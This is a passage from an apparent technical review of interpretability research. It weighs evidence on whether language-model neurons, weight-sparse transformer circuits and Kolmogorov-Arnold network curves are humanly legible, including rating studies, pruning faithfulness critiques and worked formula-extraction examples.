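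Paulo and Belrose's more recent human test used a better task, finding the intruder among five passages. But all 105 units they tested were dictionary features, so the test provides no new evidence on how features compare with neurons. The only human evidence for that comparison is still the 2023 and 2024 ratings, both of units in very small models.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another argument for dictionaries was that they gave smaller circuits. In Marks and colleagues' study, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance on verb agreement, while about 1,500 coordinates explained only half. A person can inspect 100 units in an afternoon, but 1,500 would take much longer.

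Arora and colleagues used MLP activations instead and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits. This suggests that much of the difference came from using coordinates with no privileged basis. Using neurons also avoids the error term that SAE circuits have. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their feature circuits, the model's performance dropped severely. Removing the errors in the MLP and attention outputs had less effect.

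Sparsity concerns how many units a person has to read, but a short list of neurons helps only if the neurons are readable. Three works from late 2026 address whether they are.

### Cammarata's estimate of 90%

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of its input. If *g* and *u* are the neuron's learned input weights and *w* is its fixed output vector, the neuron computes an activation *a* and adds *aw* to the residual stream:

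*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because *u* · *x* can be negative, the neuron can either add *w* or subtract it, and may do so in quite different contexts. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found pushing towards "John" does so with negative activations, which someone who looked only at its highest activations would miss.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

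The share of poles that fail doesn't determine the share of neurons affected. If 10% of poles fail, 90% of neurons have two clean poles when the failures fall in pairs on the same neurons, but only 80% do when every failure is on a different neuron. Even a neuron with two clean poles can have two unrelated functions, one for each sign.

The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, not a blinded rating study. An automated tool did at least part of the judging, and it made mistakes. It looked only at the preceding text, so it reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

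Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on the standard. Counting weaker activations brings in more related meanings, which for the Titanic neuron include other voyages and steam engines. When Cammarata checked small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

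A rater with two minutes would probably fail such a neuron. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an even harder case from the essay, a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The web addresses, once decoded, contained "pr" words.

An investigator who keeps looking for a unifying idea may also find one that the network doesn't use. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda still considers several of the essay's examples polysemantic. Looking at the same examples again is unlikely to settle such a dispute, but a description that unites them should at least predict new examples.

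### Testing descriptions by prediction

Tigges and colleagues ran tests of that kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents investigated the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which a language model then used to predict the neurons' behavior. So these scores measure how useful a description is to another model, not whether a person understands the neuron.

The judge was 95% accurate at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text. This is an easy contrast, for the same reason that the endgame neuron from the earlier example could be mistaken for a chess neuron. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how often a description gives false alarms in practice. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

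The other tests were harder. The judge simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely rationalised a list of examples would be unlikely to produce either result.

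Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each token raised the model's error by only 2.9%. If this holds widely, it answers part of the objection to top activating examples, because the weaker activations that raters skip would have little effect on the output.

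inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how far it holds. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Model family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
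| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Both figures are far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference comes from the model they chose, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and also through one shared expert. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. They kept about 18% of the active neurons if the shared expert is included, although inneratom-ai found that 12% is enough if one ranks all the neurons together.

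Comparing architectures is also harder because each expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives only the tokens that the model routes to it, and these tend to be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own routing did. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the inputs were sorted, not from the neurons. Nobody had run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when inneratom-ai posted the results in late November 2026. The same group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

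A single neuron is no harder to read when one token needs 286,000 of them, and most of the 286,000 may have little to do with the behaviour an auditor is investigating. But with so many involved, single neurons can have a high pass rate even if nobody can follow the network in full.

### What neurons contribute, as opposed to what fires them

Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the output. Since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, they could interpret that vector with a tool they call the J-lens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

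The 1% covers only cases where a neuron has more than one meaning "at once", so a neuron could help with chess on one page and Korean on another and never be counted. It is also a share of sampled cases, so the remaining 99% is not a pass rate for neurons and can't be compared with 35% or 90%. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that what a neuron adds on a given input usually has a single meaning. Someone tracing a particular answer needs to know this, but it is less help to someone who wants a permanent label for each neuron.

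Neurons chosen this way are also useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their top passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This evidence doesn't depend on what raters count as one concept, and it didn't require training a dictionary.

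### How 35% and 90% can both be right

The verdicts on ordinary neurons cover almost the whole possible range.

| Network and year of verdict | How the units were judged | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models of up to 40 layers, 2022 | Three researchers, one or two minutes per neuron | One rule fits 80% of the strongest firings | About 35% pass |
| One-layer model, 2023 | One researcher with a rubric | Fit across the whole range and with the output | Median of 0 out of 14 |
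| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Automated explanations and scores | The project's most generous measure | About 1.7% pass |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One researcher with modern AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% pass |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audit, partly automated | One main job per pole | About 90% pass |

Better networks could explain some of the rise. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. But the rise from 1.7% to 70% for GPT-2 XL must come entirely from changes in the judge and the standard, since the weights were the same.

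Time is an obvious candidate. The 2022 raters had to see a pattern quickly and by eye, whereas an AI agent can decode a web address, translate Bengali and test dozens of guesses. Suppose that *t* is the share of neurons a patient investigator could understand and *q* is the share of those that a person recognises within two minutes. Ignoring wrongful passes,

pass rate = *t* × *q*

If the 70% figure for GPT-2 XL also held for the standard models of 2022, their 35% pass rate would mean that *q* was 0.5, so half of the understandable neurons would have looked meaningless to a hurried rater. The old and new figures would then be consistent.

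The looser standard probably also contributed, but nobody has measured how much. A neuron would fail the 80% rule if its strongest activations split 60–40 between one meaning and an offshoot of it, though Cammarata might count it as having one main function. To separate the two influences, the same people would have to apply the 2022 rule to the same neurons twice, first without the new tools and then with them.

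### What this does to claims of architectural gain

The same calculation shows what SoLU may have improved. Its pass rate was about 60% in the smaller models. With *q* still at 0.5, *t* would have to be 1.2, which is impossible, so on these assumptions at least part of SoLU's gain came from neurons that were quicker to recognise. Two extreme cases fit the 60%:

- SoLU left *t* at 0.7 and raised *q* to 0.86. Its neurons were no more understandable, only faster to understand. AI tools that take their time would find nearly all of the understandable neurons in both designs, and the gain would vanish.
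- SoLU raised *t* to 1 and *q* only to 0.6. Patient investigation would then show an advantage of 30 points, more than the original study found.

Both are consistent with the 2022 ratings, but they have opposite implications for a developer today. The 70% comes from a different model and a looser standard, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, they show that quick ratings can't distinguish a network that is more understandable from one that is merely easier to understand at a glance.

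Architecture does make a difference. Cammarata's own essay describes one of the largest architectural effects reported. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After the network was retrained at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is Cammarata's judgement about one layer of one image model, so blinded raters should check it. If it holds up, the changes improved legibility with no apparent drawback, even though nobody made them for that purpose.

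It also changes the right baseline for a new architecture, which used to be neurons that people had given up on interpreting. The baseline should now be the best available account of an ordinary network, whether that account uses dictionary features or neurons that AI agents have investigated. A fair study would match the training and have the same blinded raters judge neurons and dictionary features from each design, with the same tools. It needs both kinds of unit because, in the vision results, moving from neurons to features helped ResNet50 more than VGG16. If the new design scores higher only when raters judge neurons by eye, a developer could get much of the benefit by keeping the ordinary network and changing how people read it.

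## Weight-sparse transformers: legibility measured by circuit size

Even if most neurons in an ordinary network are readable, each one connects to thousands of others, and someone tracing a behaviour has to work out which connections matter. Weight-sparse transformers remove most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights held at zero, then measured how many connections each model needed for a simple task. Like SoLU, the design is meant to make a network legible from the outset, but the main evidence that it does so is the size of the network's circuits, not human ratings of its units.

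### Training with few connections

Leo Gao separates three meanings of "sparse" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, which SoLU and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce. Circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to most others, which a dictionary of readable features does not guarantee. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, and it guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the model's own neurons and residual-stream entries as its features.

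The earlier example, in which two neurons carried chess, recipes and Korean text, shows why a limit on weights should discourage superposition. Chess and recipes each need one weight to switch on a neuron, and Korean needs two. Recovering each of the three features requires a weight from both neurons, which adds six more, for a total of ten. Giving each feature its own neuron takes only six weights, three going in and three coming out. Superposition uses fewer neurons but more weights, so training should favour one neuron per feature in a network with many neurons and few weights.

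Gao and colleagues started from a design close to GPT-2. Most of their models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, which they call channels. After each training update, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

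The weight-sparse transformers also have mildly sparse activations, since only the largest quarter pass through at several points in each layer. Making activations much sparser worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. A separate table predicts each token from the one before it, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The training data was Python code written by language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

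Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer. Mixing the stream's coordinates would almost always fill the next weight matrix with nonzero values, so the matrix would no longer be sparse. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single channel represents.

### How pruning measures a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 small Python tasks. In each, the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For every model and task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the job:

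1. They put an on-off mask on every node. A node can be an MLP neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel.
2. They fixed every switched-off node at its average value over the training data.
3. They trained the masks, leaving the model's weights alone, to make the following quantity small, where *c* sets the price of keeping a node: task error + *c* × (number of nodes kept)
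4. They adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a set target for task error.
5. They counted the edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

No person judges anything in this procedure. A circuit with 50 edges counts as more interpretable than one with 500, even if someone could explain the larger circuit and not the smaller one. Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

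Circuit size has two advantages over ratings of individual units. It applies to a whole behaviour, so nobody has to assume that the behaviour is readable because its units are. It also covers attention, which ratings of MLP neurons leave out.

### Smaller circuits, at 100 to 1,000 times the compute

Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this trade-off. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger, so circuit size depends on training length as well as architecture.

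Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent by construction. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them. In a network where 1% of weights are nonzero, the same arrangement of randomly chosen nodes would have one edge on average. The nodes in a circuit that performs a task aren't chosen at random, so this effect can't account for the whole result, but it is a good reason to count nodes as well.

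*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counts nodes in a replication with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. At the same task error, all three sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, although it may not hold for every task.

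Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed 70% of the weights from a trained vision transformer and briefly retrained it, which lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 80.4%. Circuits for recognising single categories then had 2.5 times fewer edges but used a larger share of the nodes, 42% instead of 29%. They also used about 43% of the remaining edges, compared with 32% in the dense model. Neurons and dictionary features did not become consistently more selective on automated measures. This shows that circuits can have fewer edges without their units becoming more readable, but it is only weak evidence about Gao and colleagues' models, which were far sparser and were trained that way from the start.

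The choice of unit may also make the dense baseline look worse than it should. Many of the masks are on residual channels. If nothing makes those channels special in the dense models, Arora and colleagues' objection to earlier circuit studies applies here too. A fairer test would compare sparse models with the smallest circuits anyone can find in a dense model, using any unit.

The models rank differently on the paper's second measure. Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with one of two values, treating each node as an on-off switch, and recorded how much worse the circuit performed. If the circuit still performs well, its nodes are easier to describe, because nobody has to explain the strength of their responses. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were noisy. Removing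 weights therefore made circuits smaller but seems to have made their nodes less like simple switches.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered zeros prevent it from using the faster method efficiently. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

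They therefore don't propose to train frontier models this way. Leo Gao calls having to pretrain a special model a downside, but one they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. According to his post announcing the paper, the longer-term aim is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which researchers could study for mechanisms that larger models may share.

A sparse model might also help explain an ordinary, dense one. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between the two at each layer. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the string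 with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. If bridges work on harder behaviours, a developer could keep the dense model and still benefit from sparse training, though someone would have to pay to train both.

### Three circuits traced by hand

The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits. The simplest one closes a string with the same kind of quote that opened it, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's blog post about the work describes four steps:

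1. The model represents an opening single quote in one residual channel and an opening double quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. One is a quote detector, which responds to both kinds. The other is a quote classifier, which tells them apart by the sign of its activation.
3. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote, ignores the tokens in between, and copies the classifier's value to the current token.
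4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The circuit still does the task when the researchers ablate the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete these few edges. The attention head's query, which determines what the head attends to, appeared to be constant, and they tested this simplification on ordinary training data. Fixing the query at a constant value increased the model's error by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing it increased the error by 0.000147, so a constant accounts for about 82% of what the query contributes.

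One channel in the circuit also has the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say they hand-picked this example and that not all nodes are so clean.

The second circuit counts brackets to predict whether one list or two should close at the end of a row of numbers. One attention head detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and writes the result to a single residual channel as a measure of nesting depth. A later head favours two closing brackets if this depth is above a threshold.

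The model can misjudge how deeply a list is nested because it relies on the average number of opening brackets per token, which falls as the list gets longer. Suppose it classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. In ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model distinguishes a flat list from a nested one. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1, and the model will close one list instead of two.

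Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the full, unpruned model. The errors varied with the activation of the depth channel. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by placing a misleading code comment before a flat list.

These predictions are stronger evidence than any edge count because they concern the whole model, on inputs unlike those used for pruning, and could easily have failed. The same attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. It led the researchers to a fault in an ordinary model that they might not have looked for otherwise, which is the kind of help an auditor would want. The attack's success doesn't prove that dense models count by averaging, since many other methods would also get worse on longer lists.

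The explanation is far from complete, however. The six channels it covers have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons with 1,217 edges, so it covers less than a fifth of the edges. The researchers also removed a redundant attention step and rescaled another channel to compensate. They caution that rescaling can hide superposition if people use it too freely.

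The third circuit tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the variable appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there. This explanation covers seven attention channels with 100 edges, and the researchers regard it as partial.

The researchers say the second and third circuits would probably have been difficult to trace without data made for the task. An auditor who doesn't yet know which behaviour to look for wouldn't have such data. The researchers also expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, and suggest that people may need automated tools to make sense of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply to Gao's post how the method would scale to something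 like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Apart from these three circuits, the only human evidence is a remark that random nodes are "somewhat interpretable". It was made after removing dead nodes, and it concerns models that are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. There were no blinded raters, and nobody timed the same work on a dense model. The abstract and lay summary of the paper's ICML 2026 version mention no rating study. The three researcher-days of work show that people can understand some circuits in sparse models, but not how much easier those circuits are to understand than circuits in dense models.

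### Pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task

The strongest criticism of the circuits comes from Drori's replication. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look interpretable, but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, but that is still small enough that someone could study it and explain a behaviour the model doesn't have.

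This can happen because there are so many combinations of nodes that pruning could keep. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000. Suppose that after a woman's name, one node raises the score of "when" by 4 and another lowers it by 4. The two cancel in the full model, but if pruning keeps only the first, the circuit will predict "when". A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar results with another method, suggested this kind of cancellation as the explanation.

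Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. One node in a pruned circuit had negative activations on questions and activations close to zero on other sentences, and the circuit used it to choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question. A rater who saw only the node's activations in the pruned circuit could give it a label that fits the circuit but is wrong for the original model.

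The last test is the most important for auditing, because it shows circuits making wrong predictions about new inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring back to the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman. Two rules work equally well on these:

- use the pronoun for the first name
- use the opposite pronoun to the one for the second name

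The rules give different answers on sentences where both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target cross-entropy of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Many of these circuits had implemented the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched. Anyone who read such a circuit carefully would expect the model to fail on sentences that it usually gets right.

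These results don't show that the three hand-traced circuits are wrong. Drori's models were much smaller, with two layers and about a million nonzero weights, and Drori fixed switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that averages might have been more faithful but would have added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The bracket explanation also correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new inputs, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

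Drori concludes only that the pruning algorithm is flawed. The results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. A sparse model could be easy to understand even if this way of extracting circuits from it is unreliable.

The limit is fair, but the 16-fold advantage also comes from comparing pruned circuits. If pruning can produce a mechanism that isn't in the model, a smaller circuit may only mean that the model has more convenient nodes to select. Drori suggests developing a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

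One idea for better pruning is to stop the final normalisation step from rescaling the pruned activations. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and normalisation then magnifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can have an influence they didn't have in the full model. When Drori held the scale at its original value, circuits became much larger. They also generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model, but worse in another. The commenter proposed a harsher test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the unselected nodes to ablate. This should break circuits that depend on a convenient cancellation.

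Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits were not fully faithful. Their method replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with an average. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces it with the node's value on some other input, and in their early experiments this test was much harder to pass. They argued that the loss from using averages was modest, partly because ablating the selected nodes destroyed the model's performance.

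That reverse test sometimes fails in other work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, on prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Fourteen reproduced at least 95% of the full model's effect, but ablation reduced the predicted word's probability to a fifth or less for only 11. For some prompts, much of the probability remained because other neurons supported the same word. In those cases, an auditor could not disable the behaviour by removing the circuit.

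### Automated ratings of single weights

Pruning starts from a behaviour someone has chosen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead examined one weight at a time to find when it matters across all of a model's training data. This avoids Drori's objection because the rest of the model stays in place. It is also the closest thing to a unit rating for these models, although a program does the rating.

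They set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, each of which says whether the weight matters at a given token. To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. If *E*₀ is the error of the intact model, *E*₁ the error with the weight removed everywhere and *E*ᵣ the error with the weight restored where the rule applies, then

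recovery = 1 − (*E*ᵣ − *E*₀) / (*E*₁ − *E*₀)

They also restored the weight only where the rule did *not* apply, and called the result the inverse. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5 on both recovery and the inverse, so the weight would fail.

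One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only on those tokens recovered 100% of its effect, and restoring it on all other tokens recovered none.

The study tested two sparse models and two dense ones. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on one new sample, and under a stricter standard based on the average over ten new samples.

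| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a summary for a 2026 ICML workshop, reports that the results for one new sample were 17% to 35% of nonzero weights in the sparse models and 5% to 9% in the dense ones. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model fail the stricter standard.

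Drori's two models provide the best comparison because they learned from the same stories, whereas Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia-70M differ in training data and much else. The gap between Drori's models is about 8 percentage points in all three columns. On ten new samples, its 95% interval runs from about 5.6 to 10.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Stricter testing raises the ratio between these two models from 1.6 to 6.4, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that it widens the gap between sparse and dense models holds for this pair only when the gap is measured as a ratio.

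Some of the gap may arise because single weights have smaller effects in dense models. Dense models spread their computation over many weights, so removing one usually changes so little that noise can hide any pattern. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strict test, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. The sparse models still have an advantage for someone reading weights one at a time, but a dense model's computation may be easier to read in other units, such as neurons or dictionary features.

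A passing rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. But a weight can fail because the rules are too simple to describe it. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. Rules that could use only the current token scored −0.98 at best, since a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score rose to 0.83. The rules can't easily express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the study probably misses weights that depend on meaning.

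The descriptions of the weights that do pass can add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and their rules include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In one of Drori's sparse models, a neuron that seems to detect speech verbs, such as "whispered", has input weights that raise its activation on those verbs and others that lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed". A rater who saw only the neuron's top activating examples would miss the weights that lower its activation.

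The pass rate for the same weights varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the rules, and stronger models found more rules that worked. The order of the four networks stayed the same each time, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single pass rate.

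## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: when the unit is a curve

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), every connection is a curve that anyone can plot. *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) proposes the design as an alternative to the MLP for scientists who want to extract formulas from data. The first version of the paper (2024) gives a longer description of how to read the network. As with weight-sparse transformers, the evidence for legibility is mostly worked examples rather than human ratings.

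### A learned function on every connection

An ordinary MLP node applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to a weighted sum of its inputs:

*y*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

A KAN has a learned function on each connection, and the node only adds:

*y*ⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

A KAN node applies a separate function φⱼᵢ to each input and then sums the results, whereas an MLP node sums its weighted inputs before applying a nonlinearity. Each input's contribution to a KAN node therefore doesn't depend on the other inputs, and a plot of φⱼᵢ shows it completely.

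The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. The functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues use smooth curves and allow any number of layers and nodes. Each curve is a spline plus a fixed function:

φ(*x*) = *w*₁ SiLU(*x*) + *w*₂ Σₖ *c*ₖ*B*ₖ(*x*)

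The *B*ₖ are fixed bumps, each covering a short stretch of the *x*-axis, and training sets their heights *c*ₖ. A common choice is to divide the axis into five intervals, which gives eight bumps. More intervals allow more detailed curves.

Because the bumps are fixed, a KAN layer is equivalent to an ordinary weight matrix acting on an expanded list of inputs. Liu and colleagues accept as reasonable the criticism that KANs can be rewritten as MLPs and MLPs as KANs. The difference for a reader is that a KAN shows about ten numbers together as one picture.

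### From curves to a formula

The reading procedure in *KAN* has five steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty on the size of its curves, where size means average magnitude over the data. A second penalty, on entropy, favours a few large curves over many small ones. One curve of size 1 and ten of size 0.1 have the same total size, but their entropies are 0 and ln 10, about 2.3.
2. Prune every node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has a size of 0.01 or less.
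3. Look at the remaining curves, which the software draws fainter the smaller they are.
4. Replace each curve with a named function *f*, stretched and shifted to fit: *c* *f*(*ax* + *b*) + *d*. The software can suggest candidates.
5. Train the constants *a* to *d* again and print the formula.

In the paper's example, a hypothetical user, Alice, has data generated by exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²) but doesn't know the formula. She starts with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves. Pruning leaves one hidden node and three curves: a sine wave for *x*, a parabola for *y*, and an exponential from the hidden node to the output. At *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1, the hidden node adds 1 and 1, and the output is *e*², about 7.39. After Alice replaces the curves with the matching functions and retrains the constants, the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision. The software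 then prints the formula 1.0 exp(1.0*y*² + 1.0 sin(3.14*x*)).

That drop in error is much better evidence than Alice's impression of the curves, since a wrong name would usually leave an error that retraining couldn't remove. But the check works so well only because the data have no noise and an exact formula exists.

In a harder example, the task is to find the boundary between conditions in which electrons spread through a material and conditions that trap them. The true law contains the function cosh *p*. Alice's network is 97.7% accurate before she chooses a function. Its accuracy falls to about 97% if she guesses cosh *p* and to 95.4% if she settles for a parabola. Someone who didn't know the law could reasonably keep the parabola, which is simpler but wrong.

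Naming every curve may also produce a formula that is hard to read. In knot theory, mathematicians had found that a short fraction, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), predicts a property called the signature with 83.1% accuracy. A KAN's automatic formula reached 84.0%, and its values matched the fraction's almost perfectly (*r*² = 0.997), but it was made of nested exponentials, sines and tangents. The researchers obtained something close to the short fraction only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. They also say that their knot experiments only rediscovered known relations.

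### What a rating of a curve would measure

Rating a curve avoids the main problem with top activating examples, because the plot covers both weak and strong inputs. But the task may be too easy. Almost anyone can read a smooth curve, so people would probably score close to 100% at predicting its output for a new input. Such a test could hardly distinguish a KAN that people understand from one they don't.

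The horizontal axis is harder to interpret. In the first layer, it is one of the network's inputs, but in later layers it is a sum of earlier curves. The hidden node in Alice's network has the value 1 when *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0, and also when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. She can make sense of this because only two curves feed the node. If hundreds did, the next curve could still be a perfect parabola, but nobody could describe its input.

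Even when all the inputs are clear, the purpose of a curve may not be. *KAN* includes a network that learned to multiply two numbers using the identity

2*xy* = (*x* + *y*)² − (*x*² + *y*²)

One hidden node computes *x* + *y*, and the other computes *x*² + *y*². The network squares the first, subtracts the second and halves the result, which gives *xy*. For 3 and 4, this is (49 − 25)/2 = 12. A rater could quickly identify all six curves as straight lines or parabolas, but none of them is a multiplication, so the rater would still have to do the algebra to see that the network multiplies *x* and *y*.

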